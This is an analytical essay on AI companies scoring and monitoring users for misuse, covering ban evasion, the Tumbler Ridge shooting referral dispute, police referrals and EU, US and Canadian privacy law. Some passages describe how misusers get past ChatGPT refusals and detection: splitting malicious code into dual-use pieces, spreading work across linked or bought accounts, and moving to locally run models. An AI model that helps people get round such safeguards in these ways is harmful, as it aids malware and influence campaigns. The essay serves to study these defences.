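Graded access is a compromise between restricting everyone and scoring everyone. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved users fuller access after considering who they are and what they intend to do. This suits requests that could serve either legitimate or malicious purposes. A Russian-speaking malware developer in the October 2025 report couldn't get ChatGPT to write openly malicious programs, so they asked for pieces of code that also had legitimate uses. Asking the developer to name an employer might have settled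 whether the requests were legitimate, even if reading them more closely would not have.

An applicant whom OpenAI turns down can also do something about it, such as provide a reference or proof of employment.

Vetting can fail too, because applicants can invent a convincing organization, as the influence campaigns show. The Burke Institute, an invented think tank, had a website, a street address and a list of famous experts. Another group, apparently in China, wrote to American officials and policy analysts on behalf of a consulting firm that had a website and staff profiles on LinkedIn. People who can invent a think tank can probably invent a security company, so a convincing website should be treated as weak evidence that a customer is genuine. Vetting also doesn't stop someone else from getting hold of a genuine customer's password.

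### Why an account is not a person

A risk score rates an account, and in many of the cases in OpenAI's reports, accounts correspond poorly to the people who intend harm.

Sometimes one person or team runs several accounts. The malware developer used a few. OpenAI also banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to focus on one job, such as converting browser extensions or setting up a private network. Someone who read only one account's history might have seen an ordinary programmer. The pattern became clearer when investigators looked at the accounts together and compared them with a security firm's report on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions.

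Clusters like this can also make a risk score look better at finding misusers in testing than it is. Suppose one operator has ten accounts, and a company puts seven in its training data and three in its test set. The classifier may recognise those three by the operator's habits, such as a favourite phrase or an unusual way of laying out code. The company should keep all the accounts it has linked to one operator in the same set, though it can't do this for accounts it hasn't yet linked.

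One account can also contain the words of several people. The No Bell user pasted in a manager's instructions. Scammers pasted in messages from their victims, and the romance scam in the February 2026 report used OpenAI's models to run a chatbot that talked to victims directly. Families and small offices also share logins for harmless reasons. If a teenager asks about explosives on a parent's account, the resulting risk score will be assigned to the parent.

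People can also sell accounts. One Facebook Page in the No Bell campaign was originally called "Farmtown5" before it became "Kenya Watchtower", and OpenAI thinks the campaign probably acquired it from an unrelated supplier. Buying an account would also work against a risk score based on an AI account's history. If a scammer bought an account with two years of homework questions, its score would stay low at least until the new activity outweighed the old. A sudden change in language, location or working hours could reveal the sale, but the same changes can occur when a legitimate user moves abroad or changes jobs.

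People who come back after a ban may also behave differently. In 2024, the Russian campaign that OpenAI calls "Stop News" made an unusually large number of images with ChatGPT. When it returned in 2025, it mostly wrote text, including scripts for videos that it seems to have produced with other companies' tools. A classifier trained to detect the campaign by its images would have missed that text. Recognisable websites and email addresses may last longer than habits, but a careful operator can replace those too.

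Some banned users switch to other AI models. OpenAI linked a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. Open models are even harder to monitor because people can download them and run them on their own computers, so no company has a record of the conversations.

In October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described running Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen locally.

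If the user hadn't wanted help with that report, OpenAI's records might have shown a refused request and nothing after it, just as they would if the refusal had prevented the misuse. Bans can also look successful when the activity continues elsewhere. A network that attacked the president of the Philippines kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. If a company judges its risk score by how much misuse disappears from its own product, it will count everyone who moved to a competitor as a success.

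Companies can follow some of these people by sharing what they know, and OpenAI regularly passes technical details from its investigations to others in the industry. The lead from Meta in the No Bell case shows how valuable this can be. But if one company wrongly puts an innocent person's email address or payment card on a shared list, other companies may rely on that judgement, and the person could lose access to several services.

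## The Tumbler Ridge account, flagged eight months before a shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, without telling the police. Eight months later, that user killed eight people. Journalists and lawyers have probably uncovered more about this decision than about any other decision an AI company has made on a single account.

### What happened

Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days that June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes the first *Wall Street Journal* report on the case. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and staff reviewed it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered referring the account to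 police. They decided against it and banned the account.

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. On February 10, 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at a local school, as Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reported. She wounded about two dozen others and then killed herself.

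OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company found the second account after the attacker's name became public and gave it to the police (O'Leary, 2026).

None of this seems to be in dispute. The contents of the chats took longer to emerge. In September, Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026) described a *Mother Jones* investigation of them. In December, The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) analysed more than 28,000 messages from the two accounts, going back to August 2023, or about 30 a day for two and a half years. A Chinese summary of the analysis, 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), reports that Van Rootselaar imagined mass shootings in at least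 39 conversations and that ChatGPT tried to stop or dissuade her in more than 2,000 messages.

### The dispute over the decision

About a dozen employees discussed whether to call the police. Unnamed people told the *Journal* that some investigators thought the chats might point to real violence and wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. Managers and lawyers decided not to, partly because they thought the chats were fantasy and partly because of the user's privacy.

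OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2026 that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police, DW reported. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

The families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman that month. On September 2, thirty people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, filed complaints in San Francisco, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The new complaints focus on Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, whose team handles public relations. Bond (2026) reported both sides for NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, including a reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

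| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| How serious did the chats look? | Investigators found a credible threat to real people | Staff found no credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided against a referral? | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane had no part in it, and the investigators report to Kwon |
| Why? | To protect the company's image | Public relations played no part, and staff have to weigh warning signs against privacy |

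The complaint that Bond quotes makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but can't yet prove from direct knowledge. In the quoted reply, Kwon denies that Lehane took part, but doesn't deny that some investigators wanted to call the police.

British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. The province alleges that OpenAI was negligent and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It wants damages to help pay for the town's recovery, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), that allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, so it doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's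 account.

No court has tested any of these allegations. OpenAI denies that it is legally responsible for the attacker's crimes, and has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims so that the case can go ahead in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI made its decision in the United States. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) also reports her statement that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chats. Eby says OpenAI is to blame for the September lawsuits because it walked away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

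### Credible, imminent, or both

Detection worked on the first account. The software flagged it from among hundreds of millions of users' accounts, and people read the chats. An account risk score would have added little at this point, because it could only have directed reviewers to an account they were already examining.

The plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat, while OpenAI says its staff saw no credible and imminent planning. Both could be true, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. The attack was still eight months away in June 2025, so reviewers who concluded then that no attack was imminent may well have been right. In that case, the standard was at fault, because it would miss anyone who took a long time to act.

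OpenAI has worded this threshold inconsistently. O'Leary's letter refers to "credible and imminent planning", but The Standard quotes an earlier statement that required a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". Under the earlier wording, a credible plan should have been enough for a referral even if it wasn't imminent. The difference may just be careless drafting, but a reviewer deciding whether to call the police needs to know whether a plan must be both credible and imminent.

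O'Leary wrote that under OpenAI's newer rules, which don't require the user to name a target, a method or a time, it would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". This admission is important, but she made it 16 days after the shooting, when the outcome was known. A fairer test would be to mix the June 2025 chats with those from other accounts that worried the reviewers, and give them all to people who don't know which user went on to kill.

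In the letter, O'Leary also dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If so, OpenAI may have had a second chance to report the account by reviewing earlier bans when its criteria changed. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. This precaution would take fairly little work, since staff have already read these cases once.

### The second account

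Bond reports that Van Rootselaar created the second account after the ban, but according to 凤凰网, she already had it and logged in to it two days after the ban. O'Leary wrote only that Van Rootselaar "had used a second ChatGPT account".

O'Leary describes a system that looks for banned users who "seek to create a new account". A check on new sign-ups can't catch someone who already has a spare account. When the company bans someone, it would also have to search its existing accounts for others belonging to the same person.

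It is also unclear whether OpenAI's software ever flagged the second account. Van Rootselaar reportedly used it for months to have conversations similar to those flagged in June. Either the software missed them, or it flagged them and nobody connected the account with the earlier ban. OpenAI has promised to get better at finding repeat offenders and to periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence, which would address either problem.

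A separate risk score for each account would have had the same weakness, because the second account wouldn't have inherited anything from the first.

### A ban or the police

In June 2025, OpenAI seems to have had few options between banning the user and calling the police. That autumn it added a milder one, parental controls, which can alert a parent with a linked account if a teenager shows signs of acute distress. In April 2026, it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to be notified. Neither is designed mainly for threats to other people, and both work only if the user or family has set them up.

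A ban by itself may have made things slightly less safe, because it ended the conversations that reviewers knew about while the user moved to an account they didn't know was hers. If OpenAI had left the first account open and watched it, staff might have seen the later chats. But a company that did this would be letting someone it suspected of planning violence keep using its product, which would be very hard to defend if the product then helped with that violence.

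Nobody can say whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. They would have had eight months, enough time to visit the teenager and ask about guns, but she might have told them she was writing stories. In its request to move the lawsuits, OpenAI itself pointed to other institutions involved in the case, including local police, mental health services, schools and firearms regulators. How much a report from OpenAI could have added depends partly on what those institutions already knew in June 2025.

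### The accounts nobody asks about

The case looks clearer now than it could have before the attack. 凤凰网 reports that some details in the chats later turned up in the attack, but reviewers couldn't have seen that match beforehand. The *Journal*'s 28,000 messages also include some from the eight months after the ban, and the published summaries don't show how many of the 39 conversations about mass shootings came before the June review.

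To judge even the messages they did see, reviewers also needed to know how many people write similar things and never hurt anyone. ChatGPT tried to stop or dissuade the user more than 2,000 times, which is a strong warning sign if only five users have a history like that. But if 50,000 do, most of them are presumably lonely, ill, angry or writing horror fiction, and calling the police on all of them would do a great deal of damage.

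OpenAI hasn't published how many users it banned for violent content but did not report, or what became of them. Its total of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 covers only the people it did report.

Suppose OpenAI banned 500 such users (an invented figure) in June 2025 and later found that one of them, Van Rootselaar, had attacked someone. The attack rate would be 0.2%, but with only one attack, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. Reporting everyone in a group like this could mean about 90 to 20,000 reports for each future attacker. These figures would still overstate the group's danger, because June 2025 is being examined only because someone banned that month went on to kill. A fair estimate would cover every month, including those in which no banned user later attacked anyone.

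The lawsuits have the same bias. Before the September complaints, Bond counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. These cases can reveal a lot about what went wrong, but nobody sues when a company reads alarming chats, correctly decides they are fiction and does nothing.

More referrals would also mean more work for the people who read the chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing material. If OpenAI lowers its threshold without hiring more reviewers, the team will have less time for each case and could miss another one like this because it is rushed.

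### Referrals that went ahead

The clearest example of a referral that seems to have helped is from Florida. After a breakup in March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Deputies then visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her from a series of app-generated phone numbers, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *USA Today* report.

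The sheriff's office arrested him on May 29, about six days after receiving the records, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats. He received eight years' probation under an agreement that spared him prison and a felony conviction.

OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, concludes that OpenAI's report "plausibly prevented harm". "Plausibly" is about right, because it's unclear whether the man would have killed anyone. He had told ChatGPT that he'd bought guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The police did, however, find a real woman whom he was already stalking.

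As in the Brazilian case, the police received only the user's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The missing replies mattered less here because officers could compare the messages with what he had sent the woman. The best feature of the case is that the referral gave officers something they could check, and the decisive evidence came from outside the chats.

But this case isn't much of a test of OpenAI's newer, more flexible criteria, because the user named a target, a place, a weapon and a deadline, and the chats would probably have met the 2025 standard too. The difficult cases are ones like Tumbler Ridge, where at least one of those details seems to have been missing.

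Another Florida case is harder to assess. On September 26, 2026, a woman who used Anthropic's Claude as a diary wrote that she would attack a sheriff's office, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). Anthropic reported the entry to the police. She was facing a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). No outcome appears to have been published, so it is too early to say whether the report prevented an attack or was a mistake. The fact that she wrote it in a diary could count for or against her, because people are often more honest in a diary than anywhere else, but they also use one to vent feelings they never intend to act on.

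There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI company referring a user who then turned out to be harmless. The nearest example involves Gaggle, a monitoring system on school computers, rather than a referral by an AI company. Gaggle flagged a message typed by a 13-year-old boy in Florida, and a campus police officer detained him. Firstpost reported that he said he was "just trolling" a friend, but the police still booked him into a juvenile facility.

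AI companies' referrals to police may go wrong more often than news coverage suggests. A visit that ends with officers apologising and leaving is much less likely to be reported than an arrest or a shooting. The person they visited also has little reason to publicise it, since that would mean revealing what they had typed.

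## Privacy and legal limits on scoring users

Whether a company may lawfully score its users depends on where the data came from, what the score predicts and who receives it. A company that looks for fraud in chats on its own service faces much less legal risk than one that buys people's old tweets. European law has the most detailed rules, while American law leaves companies fairly free until they disclose what a user wrote.

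### Scoring people on their own chats

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data only for the purposes it specified when it collected the data, or for compatible ones. Misuse detection can meet this test fairly easily. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* notes that OpenAI's privacy policy lists preventing fraud, illegal activity and misuse among its reasons for using prompts. A company would find it much harder to justify building a violence score from chats it had promised to use only to improve its answers.

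The company also needs a legal basis, usually "legitimate interest", which it has to weigh against its users' interests. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't, in principle, use this basis to process data to help the police prevent and detect crime, because that is unrelated to its business. A company's own interests include stopping people from using its chatbot for phishing, but not finding future criminals for the state.

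Article 9 of the GDPR is a bigger obstacle. It bars the use of data revealing political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation unless one of a few exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that the rule also covers data from which such information can be inferred. The case concerned a Lithuanian official whose partner's name could reveal his sexual orientation.

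Mu and Aletras's classifier relied partly on words such as "Islam" and "liberal". A company that trained a similar classifier on prompts might unintentionally process users' religious and political opinions, and a violence score would probably draw on what people had written about their mental health. It is unclear how far the rule on sensitive data extends, since almost any long chat history reveals something sensitive. Leaving such material out would be the safest design, but it may make the score less accurate.

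Article 22 then limits how the company can use the result. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or contractual necessity. Even when an exception applies, the user can usually demand that a person review the case.

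Losing a chatbot account would probably count as a significant effect for a translator who earns a living with it, but might not for someone who uses it to plan dinners. A company can avoid this question if its staff really make the decision. Someone who confirms 400 bans in an eight-hour shift spends an average of 72 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read a few prompts, let alone a two-year history.

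The European Commission proposed loosening these rules in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft from the member states that dropped the rewrite of Article 22. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) restates the right but adds that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. That could help a company argue that it has to automate bans because it has too many accounts to review by hand.

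None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Until the two sides agree, the original wording of Articles 9 and 22 applies.

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and some states give people rights over their data. California's rules on automated decisions cover areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care, but not access to a chatbot. An American company can probably score its users' chats for safety if it tells them it will.

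### Does the EU's ban on predicting crime apply?

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. Profiling here means any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, which would include an account risk score. The ban doesn't apply to systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

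The 2026 amendments didn't change this wording. A marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows two new bans in Article 5, on non-consensual AI-made intimate images and on child sexual abuse material, but no edits to point (d).

The ban's text doesn't mention the police, so read literally it could apply to a company that predicts which of its customers will commit fraud. The European Commission interprets it more narrowly in its 2025 guidelines. It says the ban can cover a private company that acts for the police or has a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes, as banks do for money laundering. It says the ban should not cover a company that profiles customers for its ordinary business or safety without aiming to predict a specific crime.

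Under that reading, the purpose of a score matters more than its mathematics:

| Score | Probable position under Article 5(1)(d) |
|---|---|
| Chance that a user will break the company's rules, used to limit the account | Outside the ban |
| Chance that a user will commit murder, calculated from writing style at the request of the police | Prohibited |
| The same murder score, calculated on the company's own initiative to choose whom to report | Unclear |
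| Software that helps a reviewer assess a user who has described a specific plan to kill someone | Probably outside the ban, because the reviewer already has facts to assess |

The third row is the difficult case. The Commission's guidelines exempt private scores when any connection with crime is "purely accidental and secondary", and a company that built a score to decide whom to report could hardly claim that. But the company also wouldn't be acting at the request of the police. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

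A company can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact to the profile. The Commission says any other elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". Messages about buying a gun to shoot a named person would probably meet that standard, but one old refused prompt probably wouldn't.

A system that avoids the ban still counts as high-risk if the police, or others acting on their behalf, use it to assess a person's risk of offending. High-risk systems need trained human oversight, among other things, but the amendments postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027.

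### Suspensions and appeals

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, a social network that suspends a user has to explain its decision and disclose whether software made it. The user can complain to the platform, which can't fully automate its decision on the complaint, and can then take the dispute to an outside body.

The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content, after a warning. The platform must consider how many such posts there were, what share of the person's activity they made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. Because the rule concerns repeated past acts, it does not support suspending someone whose writing merely resembles that of offenders.

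In 2024, an Amsterdam court applied both the DSA and the GDPR in a dispute between X and a user named Danny Mekić. X had made his account harder to find after its software wrongly linked one of his posts to child sexual exploitation. The court treated this as an automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for work. It did so although Mekić had kept his account, so a company can't assume that a mild restriction falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

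The EU has only partly settled whether its Digital Services Act covers chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing risks, including those to fundamental rights, elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people don't experience ChatGPT as a search engine. They think its chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI also has to assess, but nobody has decided that yet.

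The designation doesn't give banned ChatGPT users the appeal rights that Facebook users have, because those rights apply to services that distribute users' content to the public, and an ordinary chat is private. For now, someone in the EU who loses a ChatGPT account because of a score would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

### Collecting people's social media posts

An AI company that wanted to apply a misinformation score to its own users would need their past posts, a way to match those posts to their accounts, and a lawful reason to combine the two sets of data. European law makes all three difficult to obtain.

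Under the GDPR, a company that gets personal data from a source other than the people it describes usually has to tell them within a month. It can't assume that public posts are free for any use. Article 9 has an exception for sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves, which might cover a tweet in which someone says she is a Catholic. The exception is much less likely to cover a political profile that a classifier builds from 2,000 tweets about other things.

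Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from images on the internet and argued that it was serving the interests of others, including the police. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Dutch data protection authority refused to accept fighting crime as a legitimate interest in that case and fined the company more than €30 million in 2024. An AI company that collected posts to find future criminals would have much the same problem.

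Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act separately bans social scoring. The ban covers scores based on people's social behaviour or personality if they lead to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment out of proportion to what the people did. It applies to private companies as well as governments. One of the European Commission's examples of prohibited scoring is a welfare agency predicting benefit fraud from data with no apparent relevance, including behaviour on social platforms. The Commission says the ban does not cover platforms that profile their own users for safety, if they use relevant data and respond proportionately.

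The ban still applies when a person is involved in the decision if the score plays a sufficiently important role in it. It can also apply when the only consequence is closer scrutiny, because the Commission counts singling people out for extra fraud inspections as unfavourable treatment, even if they suffer no particular harm.

The company's best defence would be that the posts are relevant. That might work when a user has spent years running fake news outlets and now wants help writing articles. To justify using the posts to predict card fraud or malware, the company would need evidence that people who share misinformation misuse AI more often. Such evidence is lacking, which weakens the legal case for the score as well as the scientific one.

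Social media companies' terms also restrict scoring users. X's developer policy has long barred developers from inferring a user's political beliefs, religion, health or alleged crimes from its data. It also limits matching an X account to a person elsewhere, unless that person has agreed or would reasonably expect it. Meta's platform terms prohibit using its data for surveillance, or for deciding who is eligible for jobs, credit, insurance and the like. A misinformation score attached to named AI users would probably break X's rules even if it were accurate.

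A platform's terms of service are a contract, so they mainly bind those who accept them. In January 2024, an American judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't prohibit the data company Bright Data from collecting public information while logged out. An AI company might be able to buy posts collected this way, at least in the United States, but in Europe it would still need its own legal basis for using them.

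A few companies don't need to buy data on people's posts because they have the same owner as both a social network and an AI assistant. Meta runs both, and X has the same owner as the chatbot Grok. Such a company could compare a person's posts with their prompts, so it is the most likely to try applying a risk score based on posts to AI use. Its developer terms wouldn't stop it from using its own data, but the GDPR's purpose limits and the social scoring ban would still apply. Meta also has to follow the EU's Digital Markets Act, which generally requires companies of its size to get a user's consent before combining personal data from different services.

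### Telling the police

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents of those messages. An emergency exception lets a provider give a message to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

The Act may not cover chatbots, because Congress wrote it in 1986 with email and computer storage in mind. One part protects stored material only if the provider is limited to accessing it for storage and processing, and AI companies often reserve the right to do much more. If the Act does cover chats, its emergency exception suits a case in which a user writes that he will kill his former girlfriend this month. The exception is a poor fit for a high risk score, because a 1% chance of violence at some point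 in the next year doesn't require disclosure without delay.

The Act also defines a government body as an American one, which may be why OpenAI took the Brazilian farmer's case to the FBI instead of directly to Brazilian authorities.

Police can also make the first move by asking a company for data. OpenAI published these figures for July to December 2025:

| Type of request | Received | Data disclosed | Accounts affected |
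|---|---|---|---|
| Account information without content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| Content of chats and files | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests, which usually come with a search warrant, but only one of the ten emergency requests. It doesn't explain the difference, but it may have had no matching account or doubted that there was an emergency. Caution is sensible because criminals sometimes pose as police officers and make emergency requests to get people's data.

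Canada's federal privacy law gives companies more freedom to disclose personal information. A company may disclose it without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must then notify them in writing without delay. A company may also give information to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, ongoing or imminent crime.

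Both countries' laws allow disclosure but don't require it, and neither country seems to impose a general duty to warn on AI companies. The best-known American duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff*, a California case about a student who told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police briefly detained him and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position has to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

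That duty depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Lawyers for victims can argue that a chatbot has a similar relationship with someone who confides in it for hours a day. The company can reply that it never examined the user, has no clinical training and can't tell a patient from someone writing fiction. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may produce the first important rulings on this question. British Columbia also wants a court order against OpenAI, which could work like a reporting rule for that one company.

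Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The crime doesn't have to be imminent. If a court decided that ChatGPT counts as a hosting service for its users' chats, OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk could be too high to comply with Article 18.

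The GDPR can also allow individual reports, since its preamble treats passing on evidence of a possible crime in a particular case as a legitimate interest. This is compatible with the Meta ruling if reporting a threat that staff came across while enforcing the company's rules differs from processing everyone's data to look for criminals.

### Telling another company

AI companies might also want to share risk scores with each other. In a similar case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding how to treat the person. An AI company that sold or shared risk scores therefore couldn't simply say that the recipient made the decision.

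Under American law, a company may become a consumer reporting agency if it regularly supplies others with information about people's character or reputation for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. It then has to let people see their files and dispute errors. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had ignored these rules. It had compiled profiles from social networks and other sources and marketed them to employers.

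Sharing technical details of an attack with another company is much easier to justify than sharing a judgement about a person, such as a risk score, because the company receiving the information can check a malicious web address but has no way to check whether a person's score is fair.

### The company that looks

The law may discourage AI companies from screening users' chats. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, argues that once a company screens chats with software and human reviewers, a court may treat it as being in control of the risk, which could make it more liable than a company that never screened them. Victims may then accuse the company of negligence if it doesn't report a user, and the user may accuse it of breaching their privacy if it does.

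American law likewise requires providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but not to search for it. A company that searches thoroughly will have to make thousands of reports, while one that doesn't may have very few to make.

A risk score would make the problem worse. Suppose a company keeps a list of its 10,000 highest-scoring users and one of them attacks someone. The victims' lawyers will ask why the company ignored a person it had rated as dangerous. Nearly all the others on the list may have been harmless, but the company would struggle to explain that to a jury after a killing.

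Still, a company can't safely avoid liability by not reading users' chats. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases also claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to accept and reinforce violent thinking, and a company could face that claim even if nobody there had read a chat. The DSA reduces the legal risk of monitoring in Europe, because a service doesn't lose its protection from liability for users' illegal content just by voluntarily looking for it. But that rule doesn't settle whether the service was careless in handling a threat it found.

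정 recommends that companies settle in advance who makes these decisions and how to weigh the specificity and imminence of a threat, then keep a record that nobody can alter. That seems right, and it would also help users who want to challenge a report. Lawmakers could also protect companies that follow such a process in good faith, whether or not they report the user, because protecting only those that report would encourage companies to report too readily.

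### Privacy and preventable harm

The case for monitoring is strongest when someone has described a plan to hurt a particular person. The former girlfriend of the financial analyst in Florida had a much stronger interest in staying alive than he had in keeping his messages private. Most people accept that therapists and teachers should sometimes break a confidence to prevent such harm, and it would be odd to hold chatbots to stricter secrecy than doctors.

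This argument supports acting on threats. It gives much less support to scoring everyone, because nearly all of those people have threatened nobody.

Universal scoring may lead people to stop asking things. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might talk to a chatbot because he can't face telling a doctor, but if he expects a police visit, he may tell no one. There is some evidence that surveillance has this sort of effect. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. The study couldn't rule out every other explanation, and reading about terrorism is different from confiding in a chatbot, but scoring would very likely make some people hold back.

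Wrongful suspicion harms users even when nothing else happens, because they can't correct a score the company keeps hidden. This harm may also fall mainly on people who take religion or politics seriously, if those interests raise their risk scores.

Another risk is function creep, the tendency to use a system for things its builders didn't plan. Chicago's police used a list of likely victims to look for suspects. A score built to find people planning shootings could also be useful to an employer, an immigration office or a government looking for protesters, and it would be easy to extend. A company can promise to refuse such uses, but a court order or a new law could override that promise, so the only reliable protection is not to have the score.

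Risk scores could improve privacy for users who have already been flagged, but that is not a reason to score everyone else. Defenders of monitoring can fairly argue that AI companies already read flagged chats, and that a well-tested score might let them read fewer by clearing novelists and security engineers whom the current filters flag.

### Monitoring that reveals less

Companies can reduce these costs with designs that collect or expose less about each person, though each design also misses some misuse.

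In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying groups of users instead of individuals. Claude summarises each conversation without identifying details, and Clio gathers similar summaries into clusters. It discards clusters that are too small, so analysts see descriptions of what many people are doing rather than one person's chats. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines, a pattern that is hard to recognise from a single conversation but clear across many.

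Anonymous clustering would be a poor way to find someone planning an attack alone, because the rule that protects unusual users' privacy would also hide that person. When a company decides to act on a cluster, someone has to identify the accounts in it, which ends their anonymity.

If a company deletes chats after 30 days, nobody can steal, subpoena or reinterpret them after that. But the company also loses evidence of campaigns that unfold over months, and the long harmless histories it would need to test whether prediction works. Deletion can also hurt users, since someone accused of planning a crime may need the earlier chats to show that the message came from a novel. A better rule might be to delete scores no later than the text behind them, so that no one is judged by a score that can't be checked.

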